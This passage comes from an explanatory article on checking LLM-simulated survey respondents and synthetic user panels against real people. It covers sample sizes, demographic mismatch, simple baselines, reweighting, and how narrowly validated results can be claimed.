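With 50 people per group, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 20 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 10. A sample of 50 per group would easily show that a simulated gap of 74 points is wrong when the real gap is 5, but it couldn't distinguish a real gap of 5 points from one of 15. For many studies of small differences, checking the simulation would therefore take enough human participants to run the study without it.

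The simulated and human groups must also contain the same kinds of people. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated media habits with a national survey and found average errors of 14 to 19 percentage points, concentrated in particular combinations of group and activity. Teenagers had some of the largest apparent errors, partly because the survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19 and all the simulated ones were 19. Comparing the simulated teenagers only with real 19-year-olds removed about half of the apparent error for Gemini and about a quarter for EXAONE, a Korean model.

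A simulation should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as giving every group the survey average or using a lookup table. If it isn't, the simpler method is at least as accurate and takes less computation.

When a simulation fails the check, the remedy depends on the cause. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) distinguishes a panel with the wrong mix of customers from one with the right mix but inaccurate answers. Reweighting can fix only the first problem. The paper's procedure is designed to report that no correction is available when its conditions aren't met, which is more useful than giving an unjustified adjusted figure.

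Tests of AI agents need human participants too, and these should include the people the agent is most likely to serve badly. The nine-point difference between two simulated customers suggests that developers should also run each test with several user models and use the same set of models when comparing versions of an agent.

### What to claim

A successful validation applies only to the questions, groups and models tested. The digital twins' answers correlated better with people's answers on technology questions than on political ones, and worse when one answer was more socially acceptable. A company that has validated its simulated customers on phone features therefore knows little about how well they predict views on immigration, or even privacy.

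Without a human comparison, a simulation can't support the conclusion "Women prefer the second design." It can support "GPT-5.6-Sol chose the second design more often with these female personas," which may be enough to decide what to test next. Zhu and colleagues describe their own results as hypotheses for studies with people. The opposite rankings of the two engagement letter drafts give the firm good reason to show both to some real clients before sending either to everyone.
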